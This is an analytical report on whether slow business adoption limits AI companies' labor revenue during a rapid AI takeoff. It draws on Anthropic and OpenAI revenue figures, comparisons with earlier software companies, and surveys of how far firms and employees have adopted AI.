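# Business adoption as a limit on AI labor revenue during a takeoff

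## What does it mean to say that business adoption limits AI labor revenue?

AI labor revenue is the money customers pay for AI to do work they would otherwise pay people to do. A law firm adds to it by buying AI contract review instead of hiring another paralegal, as does a software company that pays for an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to do part of its programming. Business adoption limits the revenue of sellers such as Anthropic and OpenAI whenever a model could do a piece of work but firms have not yet arranged for it to do so.

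The delay matters most during a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some researchers think a takeoff could last only months, and large firms seldom change how they work that quickly. An AI company could therefore have a system more capable than any of its customers' employees and still earn about what it earned the quarter before.

### How revenue feeds AI progress

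*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a post for the research group Epoch AI, describes a "compute feedback loop". Better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more computing power (compute), and the compute is used to make better AI.

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that more compute raises an AI company's revenue in two ways. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of its model for customers. It can also train a better model, for which customers will pay more. If a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a knowledge worker, it could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, and its owner would want to buy many more. The article puts the recent growth of leading AI companies' compute at three to four times a year and of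 their revenue at four to five times. Those rates are consistent with this feedback loop but do not prove it, since investors have paid for much of the compute.

Investors, however, are betting on future revenue. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity. That is about eleven years of revenue at the October pace. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors facing such uncertainty will pay for some compute and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on more.

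In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive why the company was not buying far more compute if it expected extremely capable AI so soon. Amodei replied that data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so a buyer has to guess its revenue in advance. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of about $10 billion. On that trend it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But Amodei said that a company that bought compute for the full trillion and took in $800 billion would go bankrupt. It therefore has to buy less and risk having too little compute to meet demand. Doubt about adoption can thus slow the loop even if adoption turns out to be quick.

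### Why a software takeoff could outrun it

Some ways of improving AI take much longer than others. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, and fine-tuning an existing model takes much less. Getting new technology into chip factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years.

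In a software takeoff, AI improves AI software on chips that already exist, so only the shortest of these delays applies. The company uses its models for its own research, in workflows it already controls, so it doesn't need customers to take part. Revenue from customers takes longer to contribute, because firms must first hand over work and pay for it, and the AI company must then turn the payments into running chips. If the takeoff lasts six months and a data center takes a year or more to build, the chips bought with revenue earned during the takeoff will start running after it has ended.

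Software improvement may not be able to sustain itself in this way. Forethought gives roughly even odds that the software loop alone would make progress accelerate. 80,000 Hours describes another camp, which includes many economists, that expects little from software alone and thinks the change will take 5 to 20 years, driven mainly by chips and robots. Slow adoption would hold back AI progress itself in that slower scenario, but would mostly hold back revenue in a software takeoff.

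### Revenue as a product of four factors

For any kind of work, a simple multiplication gives the revenue:

AI labor revenue = wages paid for the work × share of it that AI can do × share of that which firms have handed over × price of AI as a fraction of the wage

Large estimates in this debate often include only the first factor. Patel put the world's wage bill at more than $50 trillion a year. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus points to more than $40 trillion of annual value from knowledge workers, but cautions that this is not the revenue available to companies that sell models. According to an earlier press report, Anthropic was preparing to tell investors of a "total addressable market" above $30 trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*, explains the term as the annual revenue a company would have if it captured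 the whole relevant market. That amounts to setting the other three factors in the multiplication above to one.

The two middle factors are hard to measure. In a study of AI and the labor market, Anthropic compared the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up with the tasks people were using its Claude models for at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, the shares were 94 percent and 33 percent. These figures do not quite show that firms have handed over about a third of what they could. The 94 percent includes any task that a model, in some cases with extra software, could make at least twice as fast, even if the model could not do the task alone, and the ratings date from early 2023. The 33 percent excludes the use of rival products. It also counts a task as covered once Claude's work-related traffic includes enough of it, even if people still do most of that task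 across the economy.

The study is more useful for explaining why a gap exists. Some of the gap comes from weaknesses in the models, and some from legal constraints, the need for particular software, and human checks. One example is authorizing drug refills for pharmacies, a task rated as fully within a language model's reach, but which Anthropic had not observed Claude doing.

Price, the last factor, depends heavily on competition. An AI that costs $2 an hour to run might sell for close to a worker's wage if only one company offers it, and for little more than $2 if several do. Lorica expects prices to fall as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, improve. A lower price reduces the revenue from each task but encourages firms to give AI more tasks, so total revenue could rise or fall.

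The wage bill isn't fixed either. Lorica observes that when software becomes cheaper to produce, companies may build more of it, whereas processing insurance claims faster may just leave less work to do. The multiplication is most useful for keeping the four questions separate.

### A worked example

Suppose firms pay $1 trillion a year in wages for one kind of office work. If AI can do half of that work, firms have handed over a tenth of that half, and AI costs a fifth as much as the workers, AI revenue is $1 trillion × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or $10 billion a year.

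Now suppose that a takeoff lets AI do all of the work instead of half. The second factor doubles, but at first firms have handed over none of the work that has just become possible. They still give AI the same $50 billion worth of work, which is now a twentieth of what it could do instead of a tenth. Revenue is $1 trillion × 1 × 0.05 × 0.2, which is still $10 billion. The most that AI companies could earn at that price has doubled, from $100 billion to $200 billion. The better AI raises actual revenue only if it leads firms to hand over work faster or to pay more for the work they have already handed over.

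### A limit on the level and a limit on the growth rate

The claim that adoption limits revenue can mean two things. The first is that firms will never hand over some of the work, perhaps because the law requires a person or clients insist on one. This limits the level of revenue. If firms in the example always keep 30 percent of the work for people, revenue at the same price will never exceed $140 billion, however long the AI companies wait.

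Or they may mean that firms hand work over slowly, which limits how fast revenue grows even if firms will eventually hand over everything. The table continues the example from the day AI can do all the work, with the same 30 percent exclusion and price.

| Time since the gain in ability | Revenue if the work handed over doubles each year | Revenue if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 billion | $10 billion |
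| 6 months | $14 billion | $32 billion |
| 1 year | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| 2 years | $40 billion | $140 billion (limit reached) |
| 4 years | $140 billion (limit reached) | $140 billion |

At six months, the permanent limit has not affected either column. Two forecasters who agree on the speed of automation should predict the same revenue for that date, even if one expects firms to automate everything eventually and the other expects them to stop at 70 percent. So for a takeoff lasting months, the growth rate matters, and the claim that some jobs will always need a human has little bearing on revenue unless the same obstacles also slow the automation of other work.

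You and Bye raise a similar question about the revenue growth of the past four years, which they attribute partly to better models and partly to diffusion, the spread of a technology across firms and across tasks within each firm. Diffusion tends to follow an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then slowing again as the technology runs out of new users. If each jump in ability starts a new curve, revenue can keep growing as long as models improve, but if all of AI is on a single curve, growth will fade even while models improve. You and Bye are nearly certain that revenue would keep growing for a while if model progress stopped tomorrow, which implies that firms have yet to adopt much of what current models can do.

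### The terms for measuring it

Growth on the extensive margin comes from new customers, and growth on the intensive margin comes from existing customers using more. The two are easy to confuse in company figures. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reports that the number of Anthropic customers paying $100,000 or more rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in a year. Some of those were new, and others will have been small customers whose spending grew past the threshold. Net revenue retention is a cleaner measure of the intensive margin because it compares what the same customers pay now with what they paid before. Lorica puts Anthropic's at 900 percent, which means those customers now pay nine times as much, though most started small.

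A run rate is recent revenue scaled to a full year. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes the usual method as multiplying the latest month by 12. By Ehsan's account, Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. Recognized revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. Anthropic's run rate at the end of October 2026 was about $81 billion, while its recognized revenue for the July to September quarter, multiplied by four, was about $68 billion. Most of the difference is growth between the two periods.

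In a takeoff, the difference between a company's run rate and its recognized revenue for the full year could become very large. The run rate would show a jump in revenue within weeks, though a holiday or one unusual month can also distort it. The full-year figure would average the jump with the months before it. Both measures include sales that replace nobody's paid work, such as subscriptions for private use, so they overstate the company's AI labor revenue.

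### Where the delay comes from, and how long people expect it to be

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it is useful in most industries and prompts further inventions in each. Buying such a technology is usually easier than making the complementary investment, meaning the spending on processes, skills, data and software without which the technology yields little. Before a firm makes that investment in AI, its legal, security and compliance staff have to approve the system, and its leaders have to justify the budget and explain the plan to the managers below them. Engineers have to connect the AI to the firm's older software and give it the right permissions. Someone has to check the output, and the verification cost, meaning the cost of checking AI work well enough to rely on it, can use up the saving on wages. In some occupations licensing rules require a qualified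 person, and in many more the firm has to settle who will pay for the AI's mistakes or insure the firm against them.

Amodei gave Patel the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer can set it up with almost no effort, yet enthusiasts and young startups adopt such products many months before a large food company does.

Opinions about the total delay range from decades to almost nothing. Those who expect decades are thinking of how electricity and computers spread through business. *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, likewise treats diffusion rather than capability as the binding constraint, and holds that "adoption happens at human speed".

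Amodei expects adoption to be "extremely fast, but not instant". He suggested that trillions in revenue would follow one or two years after extremely capable AI arrives, and was skeptical that it could take as many as five.

Others think firms would adopt sufficiently capable AI with almost no delay, because it would be a drop-in remote worker, which a firm could take on like a remote employee without redesigning anything. Patel comes close to this view, though he allows for a slight slowdown. He told Amodei that "diffusion is cope", meaning an excuse people use when a model cannot do the job. If that is right, firms have handed over so little work mainly because AI can do less of it than the estimates suggest.

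## How fast has AI lab revenue grown compared with earlier software companies?

Anthropic's run rate rose from about $1 billion in January 2025 to about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. OpenAI started larger and grew more slowly, but its run rate tripled in the year to August 2026. You and Bye judge that both companies are growing about as fast as, or faster than, any previous company of their size. This growth is the best evidence against a long adoption delay, because revenue could not have grown this fast if firms had taken up AI as slowly as they took up computers. The strength of this evidence depends on what the figures count and whether the growth can last.

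### Anthropic's run rate

For most of this period, the only public figures for Anthropic's run rate came from press reports and the company's own announcements. The investment firm InterCapital collected the figures up to April 2026. The May figure comes from Fortune (2026), and the July figure comes from an unnamed source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The October figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock listing. It was $10 billion higher than the September 30 figure, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026).

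| Date | Run rate | Growth since the row above, if it continued for a year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $1 billion | |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 9-fold |
| Early April 2026 | $30 billion | about 100-fold |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | about 20-fold |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | about 6-fold |
| September 30, 2026 | $71 billion | 1.7-fold |
| October 31, 2026 | $81 billion | 4.7-fold |

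The spring dates are approximate, so the multiples for April and May are rough. Yearly multiples also make short bursts of growth look much larger. InterCapital quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026, when the run rate went from $9 billion to about $30 billion. That figure makes sense only as a yearly rate, because a company that tripled every quarter would grow 81-fold in a year.

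### Checking the run rate against recognized revenue

Recognized revenue moves more slowly than a run rate and is harder to inflate. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third, compared with $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to figures from the amended prospectus in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). EconoTimes reports $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter.

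Multiplying each of those quarters' revenue by four gives about $19 billion, $46 billion and $68 billion, which match the run rates well. The first figure lies between the run rates at the start and end of that quarter, $9 billion and $30 billion, and the third lies between the July and September run rates. So the leaks to the press were about right, though nobody could check them at the time.

Press coverage in September put Anthropic's run rate above $100 billion, which does not fit the other figures. A $100 billion run rate is about $7.7 billion every 28 days, but Anthropic's recognized revenue for the whole quarter averaged $5.2 billion per 28 days. The prospectus implies a run rate of about $71 billion at the end of September. The press may have reported the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI, which You and Bye put at $105 billion in August, but this is only a guess.

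The prospectus cautions that no outside party has verified the run rate, and Ehsan adds that the figure can include charges to customers Anthropic later finds to be breaking its usage policies.

Full-year accounts have the opposite problem, because they lag behind a fast-growing company's current revenue. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion. That is about half its run rate at the end of the year, and slightly less than its revenue in the next three months.

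### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

In late September 2026, people familiar with OpenAI's finances told Mills that its run rate was almost $70 billion, up more than 70 percent since the start of July. By mid-November, the run rate reported in the press was much lower, at about $50 billion in GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported revenue of $10 billion for the July to September quarter, almost three times the figure a year earlier.

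The only explanation for the change in the run-rate figure from $70 billion to $50 billion comes from a small news site. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes it partly to different accounting treatment. The lower figure is consistent with the $10 billion in quarterly revenue that OpenAI reported to investors. If the run rate had climbed by 70 percent to $50 billion during the quarter, it would have averaged about $40 billion, which gives revenue of about $10 billion. If it had climbed by 70 percent to $70 billion, it would have started at about $41 billion and averaged about $55 billion, and OpenAI would have booked nearly $14 billion. Both figures may therefore describe the same growth, counted in two ways.

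OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud platforms differently. Anthropic books everything the customer pays, whereas OpenAI books only its own share (You and Bye). If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and OpenAI would record $80. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it is, but it has little effect on either company's growth rate unless the share of sales made through cloud platforms changes.

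The next table compares the two companies. For the first three dates, OpenAI's figure is You and Bye's combined total minus Anthropic's run rate.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | $5.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $9 billion | $21 billion | $30 billion |
| Around the start of April 2026 | $30 billion | $25 billion | $55 billion |
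| August 2026 | $65 billion | $40 billion | $105 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | $50 billion | $121 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | $50 billion | $131 billion |

OpenAI's August figure may be based on the older way of counting. If so, the combined total has grown somewhat faster since August than the table shows.

Not all of this is AI labor revenue. InterCapital estimates that business customers provide about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and Blake reports that their share of OpenAI's revenue passed half in the third quarter. Those shares imply that businesses were paying the two companies around $95 billion a year by the end of October. That figure includes purchases that don't replace anyone's paid work, and it leaves out personal subscriptions that people use at work.

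### Has growth slowed?

Anthropic's revenue run rate grew from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October. At that pace, it would grow 2.4-fold in a year, compared with about 100-fold at the pace of early 2026.

Growth in recognized revenue has also slowed, but less sharply. Nolan reports growth of about 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would grow 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice the pace that the run rate implies. The two measures differ because quarterly accounts compare the average for July to September with the average for April to June, so the third-quarter figure still includes growth from May and June. The run rate since July excludes that growth, so it is the better guide to the current pace.

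It is also a noisy guide. Growth nearly stalled in August and September, then picked up sharply in October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had expected something like this. Mowshowitz attributed the weak third quarter to users' dislike of several Anthropic models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable, and also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in those months. If that is right, some of the slowdown came from Anthropic losing ground to a competitor and is weak evidence of how fast firms are adopting AI.

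Falling prices explain only a small part of the slowdown in revenue growth. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With that money added back, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47 percent.

Epoch AI suggested, while Anthropic was still the smaller company, that Anthropic's growth might have started slowing, since it had been sevenfold a year since July 2025, down from tenfold. Epoch also reported that both companies expected slower growth in 2026 than their past trends implied. Instead of slowing, Anthropic's run rate more than tripled between February 2026, when it was $14 billion according to the newsletter Augment Pulse, and May.

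The present slowdown looks more lasting because Anthropic is now far larger and OpenAI appears to have stopped growing for a time as well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its projections. Because OpenAI didn't grow in October, the two companies' combined run rate grew by about 8 percent that month, or 2.6-fold a year, even though Anthropic had a very good month.

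Anthropic's prospectus contains no revenue forecast, but Ehsan reports that it contains a warning that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence about when growth will slow or by how much. Growth will almost certainly slow, though, because a company with $81 billion of revenue that kept growing a hundredfold a year would pass $8 trillion within twelve months.

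### Earlier software companies

Even revenue that grows 2.4-fold a year is growing by 140 percent. You and Bye write that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely grow by even 100 percent a year. They quote the research newsletter Exponential View, which finds that growth at traditional software companies spikes and then levels off one or two years after they find a product that customers want. OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing by more than 100 percent a year long after that point.

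The table below compares Anthropic and OpenAI with Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business), Google and Salesforce. It uses recognized revenue throughout because run rates would make the AI companies look better. The 2025 and 2026 figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. The other figures are reported annual revenue.

| Company | Earlier revenue | Later revenue | Growth | Time taken |
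|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5.5 billion | $68 billion | 12-fold | 1 year |
| OpenAI | about $14 billion | $40 billion | 3-fold | 1 year |
| AWS | $7.9 billion (2015) | $80 billion (2022) | 10-fold | 7 years |
| Google | $6.1 billion (2005) | $66 billion (2014) | 11-fold | 9 years |
| Salesforce | $5.4 billion (fiscal 2015) | $38 billion (fiscal 2025) | 7-fold | 10 years |

AWS is the closest match because it also sells computing by usage, mostly to businesses. In 2021, when AWS was about as big as Anthropic is now, its revenue grew by 37 percent. OpenAI has grown more slowly than Anthropic, but AWS took about three years to grow as much as OpenAI did from a similar starting point.

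Some of Anthropic's growth came at OpenAI's expense, so You and Bye add the two companies' revenue together to avoid counting shifts between them as growth. The combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. None of the older companies in the table grew nearly that fast once it had billions in revenue.

Anthropic's customers are also less firmly committed than Salesforce's. Salesforce mostly sells subscriptions for a set number of users, so most of next year's revenue is already under contract. Much of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst calls that revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Usage fees help explain why revenue has risen so fast, because a customer can double or halve its spending without signing anything. They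 also make a given amount of AI revenue less secure than the same amount of subscription revenue.

AI revenue also costs more to earn. Once a software company has written its product, serving another customer is cheap, but every task an AI agent performs uses computing power. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue, although $2 billion of that was for matching employees' charitable donations. OpenAI's operating loss was about $10.9 billion, by GameBusiness.jp's figures, on revenue of $10 billion. Those losses include spending on research and on training future models, so neither company is necessarily selling below cost. But investors' money lets both companies charge less than they would need to if customers had to cover all their expenses, and some customers might leave if prices rose.

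AWS is becoming a less useful comparison because it now sells computing power to Anthropic. AWS revenue grew by 39 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $46 billion, and Ehsan notes that Amazon does not disclose how much of that came from Anthropic. The older AWS figures in the table predate these sales.

These differences affect how secure and profitable the revenue is more than how fast it grew. Differences in accounting might change Anthropic's total by about a fifth, which is far too little to explain the gap between one year and seven.

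### Progress or diffusion?

The record shows that firms can increase their spending on AI very quickly, but not whether they did so mainly because the models improved or because of diffusion. You and Bye argue that future growth depends on the cause. Growth from better models can last as long as the models keep improving, whereas growth from diffusion usually slows substantially after a few years.

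One interpretation in an August 2026 analysis is that coding agents crossed a threshold in late 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. On this view, agents had been useful helpers but became good enough for companies to give them large amounts of programming, and revenue jumped.

OpenAI's revenue followed a similar pattern after it launched ChatGPT. The company made $28 million in 2022, including the first month after the launch. Its revenue run rate reached $1 billion during 2023, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye think revenue growth from coding agents might quickly slow in the same way.

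The figures since August fit that reading fairly well. Anthropic's growth was fastest in the quarter after Opus 4.5 came out and had slowed a lot by the autumn, as one would expect if many software teams started using agents within a few months of each other and then had less use left to add. But competition with OpenAI could also have produced much the same pattern. Mills reports that OpenAI's sales to businesses more than doubled during the months when Anthropic's growth was weakest.

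More thresholds could follow. You and Bye suggest that the next might be agents that can take on large projects or automate office work well beyond programming. Either could start a new S-curve of adoption. If no such threshold is within reach, revenue will settle at whatever customers will pay for coding agents and chatbots.

The start of 2026 provides the best evidence on adoption delays. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled within about four months of the suspected threshold. In programming, at least, a large gain in revenue followed a large gain in ability within months. But programming is probably the easiest case, because the work is already digital, the buyers are comfortable with new software, and a developer can try an agent without waiting for the rest of the company to reorganize. A similar gain in the ability to do accounting or insurance work might take much longer to appear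 in revenue, and the figures so far don't test that.

You and Bye calculate that if the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They describe this calculation as done "very naively" and do not present it as a forecast. They use it to show that either growth will slow within those six years or AI will have reshaped the whole economy.

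The other calculation is easier to test. If models keep improving and combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, they expect diffusion alone to make AI a trillion-dollar industry eventually, even if models stopped improving at that point. Revenue was $131 billion a year at the end of October, so it would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year to reach $300 billion by August 2027. That is a little faster than Anthropic's revenue has grown since July, and much faster than OpenAI's has grown recently.

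## How far have businesses adopted AI by late 2026?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and about one US employee in six uses it every day. Both shares have been rising by three or four percentage points every six months. That seems far too slow to explain why the combined revenue of the two largest AI companies more than quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026. Revenue probably grew so fast because a small minority of firms, especially those that write a lot of software, spend far more on AI than the rest and have increased their spending very quickly.

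### Why surveys disagree

Estimates of the share of firms using AI in 2026 run from under 20 percent to almost 90 percent, mostly because researchers count different things.

A hypothetical insurer with 100 employees has bought a chatbot license for each of them. This year 50 have tried the chatbot, and 15 use it daily. The insurer has also handed one whole task, sorting incoming claims, to an AI agent. Someone surveying firms would count one adopter, and someone surveying employees would count 50 users or 15, depending on the question. Neither would learn about the claims sorting, although it is the clearest case of AI labor revenue.

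Weighting matters too. Most firms are small, so a researcher who counts every firm once gives a bakery the same weight as a bank.

### The Census Bureau's survey of firms

Between 17 and 20 percent of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Fortune put the share at about a quarter in December.

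Older figures from the same survey are not comparable. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). It now asks about "any of its business functions", which brings in uses such as marketing and bookkeeping, so comparing figures from before and after the change overstates growth. On the old question alone, the share of firms using AI grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

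The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared those answers with firms' later use. Firms greatly overestimated their use in 2023, but their more recent forecasts were close. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use AI, and just over 21 percent were using it by the second quarter of 2026. Firms seem to decide on a first purchase months ahead, which suggests that the number of adopters won't jump in a single quarter. Nobody knows whether that would hold if AI suddenly became much more capable.

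*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses a special set of Census questions to examine how firms use AI. Around the start of 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI, but those firms employed about 32 percent of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used it. Most adopters made limited use of AI, with 57 percent using it in only three or fewer business functions.

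### Surveys of employees

The pollster Gallup surveys more than 20,000 US employees at a time, drawn from a randomly recruited panel. The latest results come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running tracker, and the earlier ones from two articles by Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

| Employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
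|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Daily use grew by 60 percent in a year, while the share of employees who use AI at all grew by less than 20 percent. Employees who had already tried AI were using it more often. Daily use is highest in technology, at 44 percent of employees, followed by finance at 29 percent and professional services at 24 percent. No other industry exceeds 17 percent.

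Even people who use AI daily may use it only briefly. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a separate national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 45.2 percent of workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for their jobs, but workers spent only 6.3 percent of all work hours using it. It saved time equal to 2.2 percent of all work hours, or about two hours per user in a 40-hour week.

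In the same survey, 40.7 percent of workers were using generative AI in November 2025, when firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI employed only about 32 percent of workers. If both surveys are right, at least a fifth of the workers using AI were at firms that reported not using it. Some of these workers were probably using personal accounts, so their employers had neither bought AI nor delegated work to it.

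### Surveys of managers and executives

Senior managers report much more adoption than the Census Bureau finds. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that about 70 percent of firms used AI. Firm size can explain only part of the gap, because the Census figure is only 32 percent even when weighted by employment. Executives may also count informal use by staff, which Census respondents might leave out. More than 80 percent of firms in the executive survey reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

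In an online survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI in at least one function (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). The sample leans toward big companies, as 36 percent of the 1,719 respondents, who came from 97 countries, worked for organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

Only 37 percent of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organization's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, even though AI companies' sales grew several-fold over that year. Just 6 percent said AI accounted for at least 5 percent of operating profit and described its value as significant. Yet 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. These are managers' impressions, since few companies can separate AI's effect on profit from everything else that affected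 it.

McKinsey's questions about agents come closest to measuring whether firms have handed over whole tasks. Among organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent were "scaling" agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent. Scaling means an organization has moved beyond pilots, so these figures don't measure how much work the agents do.

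### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT Enterprise

Survey respondents can misremember or guess. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, avoid this problem by using OpenAI's own records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that an employer buys and manages for its staff. They built four samples:

- The main sample follows organizations that adopted the product between January 2024 and March 2026, week by week.
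- The job-title sample covers 1,764 organizations and 17.4 million messages, measured six months after each organization adopted.
- The task sample is a subset of 973 of those organizations, whose 8.7 million messages an automated system sorted into 60 kinds of task.
- The financial sample links 417 US public companies that use the product to their accounts, and compares adopters with 11,784 public companies that have no matching account.

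In March 2026, the product generated about seven times as much text for all customers as it had in June 2025. For firms that had adopted it by June 2025, it generated about four times as much. Those firms therefore accounted for about half of the growth, and newer customers accounted for the rest.

Usage sped up in early 2026 at all of these firms, whether they had adopted the product two years or a few months before. A common cause, such as a better model, fits this timing better than firms simply learning to use the product, which should have sped up usage among older customers first. Chatterji and colleagues do not identify a common cause, but it was probably not coding agents, because Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, generated only a small part of the text. Better models may therefore have increased ordinary office use at about the time that use of coding agents rose sharply.

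The amount of text generated is a poor measure of revenue, however. A customer that pays a fixed price per employee can generate four times as much text without paying more, and a longer answer isn't necessarily worth more.

The companies that adopted were large, with a median revenue of $2.3 billion and a median workforce of 2,934, compared with $210 million and 424 for the public companies without an account. Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest. But large adopters used the product less per employee than small ones, so adoption by a big company may mean fairly light use. Adopters had also tended to spend more on research and on sales and administration in earlier years. Chatterji and colleagues take this as a sign that AI depends on complementary investment, although the link with sales and administrative spending was no longer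 statistically significant once they left out technology and research-heavy industries.

At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff were only 11 percent of weekly users, while managers and directors were 24 percent. Early-career workers were 7 percent of users but sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. Writing documents was the most common task, and more than half of users did it in a given week.

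All five researchers list OpenAI as an affiliation, and two of them, Holtz of Columbia and Tambe of the Wharton School, did the work as its paid contractors. Outsiders cannot check the records, and OpenAI benefits from evidence that its customers are increasingly using its product. The financial sample includes only a random selection of matching customers, to protect commercial information, so it doesn't show how many public companies have bought the product. The data also exclude rival products, personal accounts and software that customers build on OpenAI's models, so a company in the comparison group may be a heavy user of Claude. Still, the researchers are cautious in their conclusions and warn that rapid adoption should not be equated with "immediate productivity transformation".

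### How shallow adoption can produce record revenue

Surveys count a firm that spends $2,000 a year on AI the same as one that spends $250,000, though the second brings in 125 times as much revenue for AI sellers. In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 firms, the share using AI rises from 18 to 25 percent in a year, roughly as in the Census figures. Twenty of the firms write software, and each has 50 programmers. Each programmer's AI agents cost $1,000 a year at the start of the year and $5,000 a year by the end. The other adopters have a few chatbot subscriptions each.

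| Firms | Number | Yearly spending per firm, start | Yearly spending per firm, end | Total, start | Total, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firms | 20 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Other firms already using AI | 160 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| New adopters | 70 | $0 | $2,000 | $0 | $140,000 |
| Firms without AI | 750 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| All firms | 1,000 | | | $1,320,000 | $5,460,000 |

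Revenue in this economy grows about fourfold, close to the actual revenue growth of Anthropic and OpenAI in the first ten months of 2026. Existing customers using more AI (the intensive margin) account for 97 percent of the increase, and new customers (the extensive margin) account for 3 percent. If surveyed, almost every firm would truthfully report using little or no AI.

The example exaggerates the pattern. Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while spending by its existing customers grew ninefold. If those two figures cover the same period and customers, existing customers accounted for 8/11 of the growth, or 73 percent. For ChatGPT Enterprise, the share was about half, measured by amount of text rather than revenue. A customer new to Anthropic may have moved from OpenAI, so one company's figures overstate how much of the industry's growth comes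 from firms new to AI.

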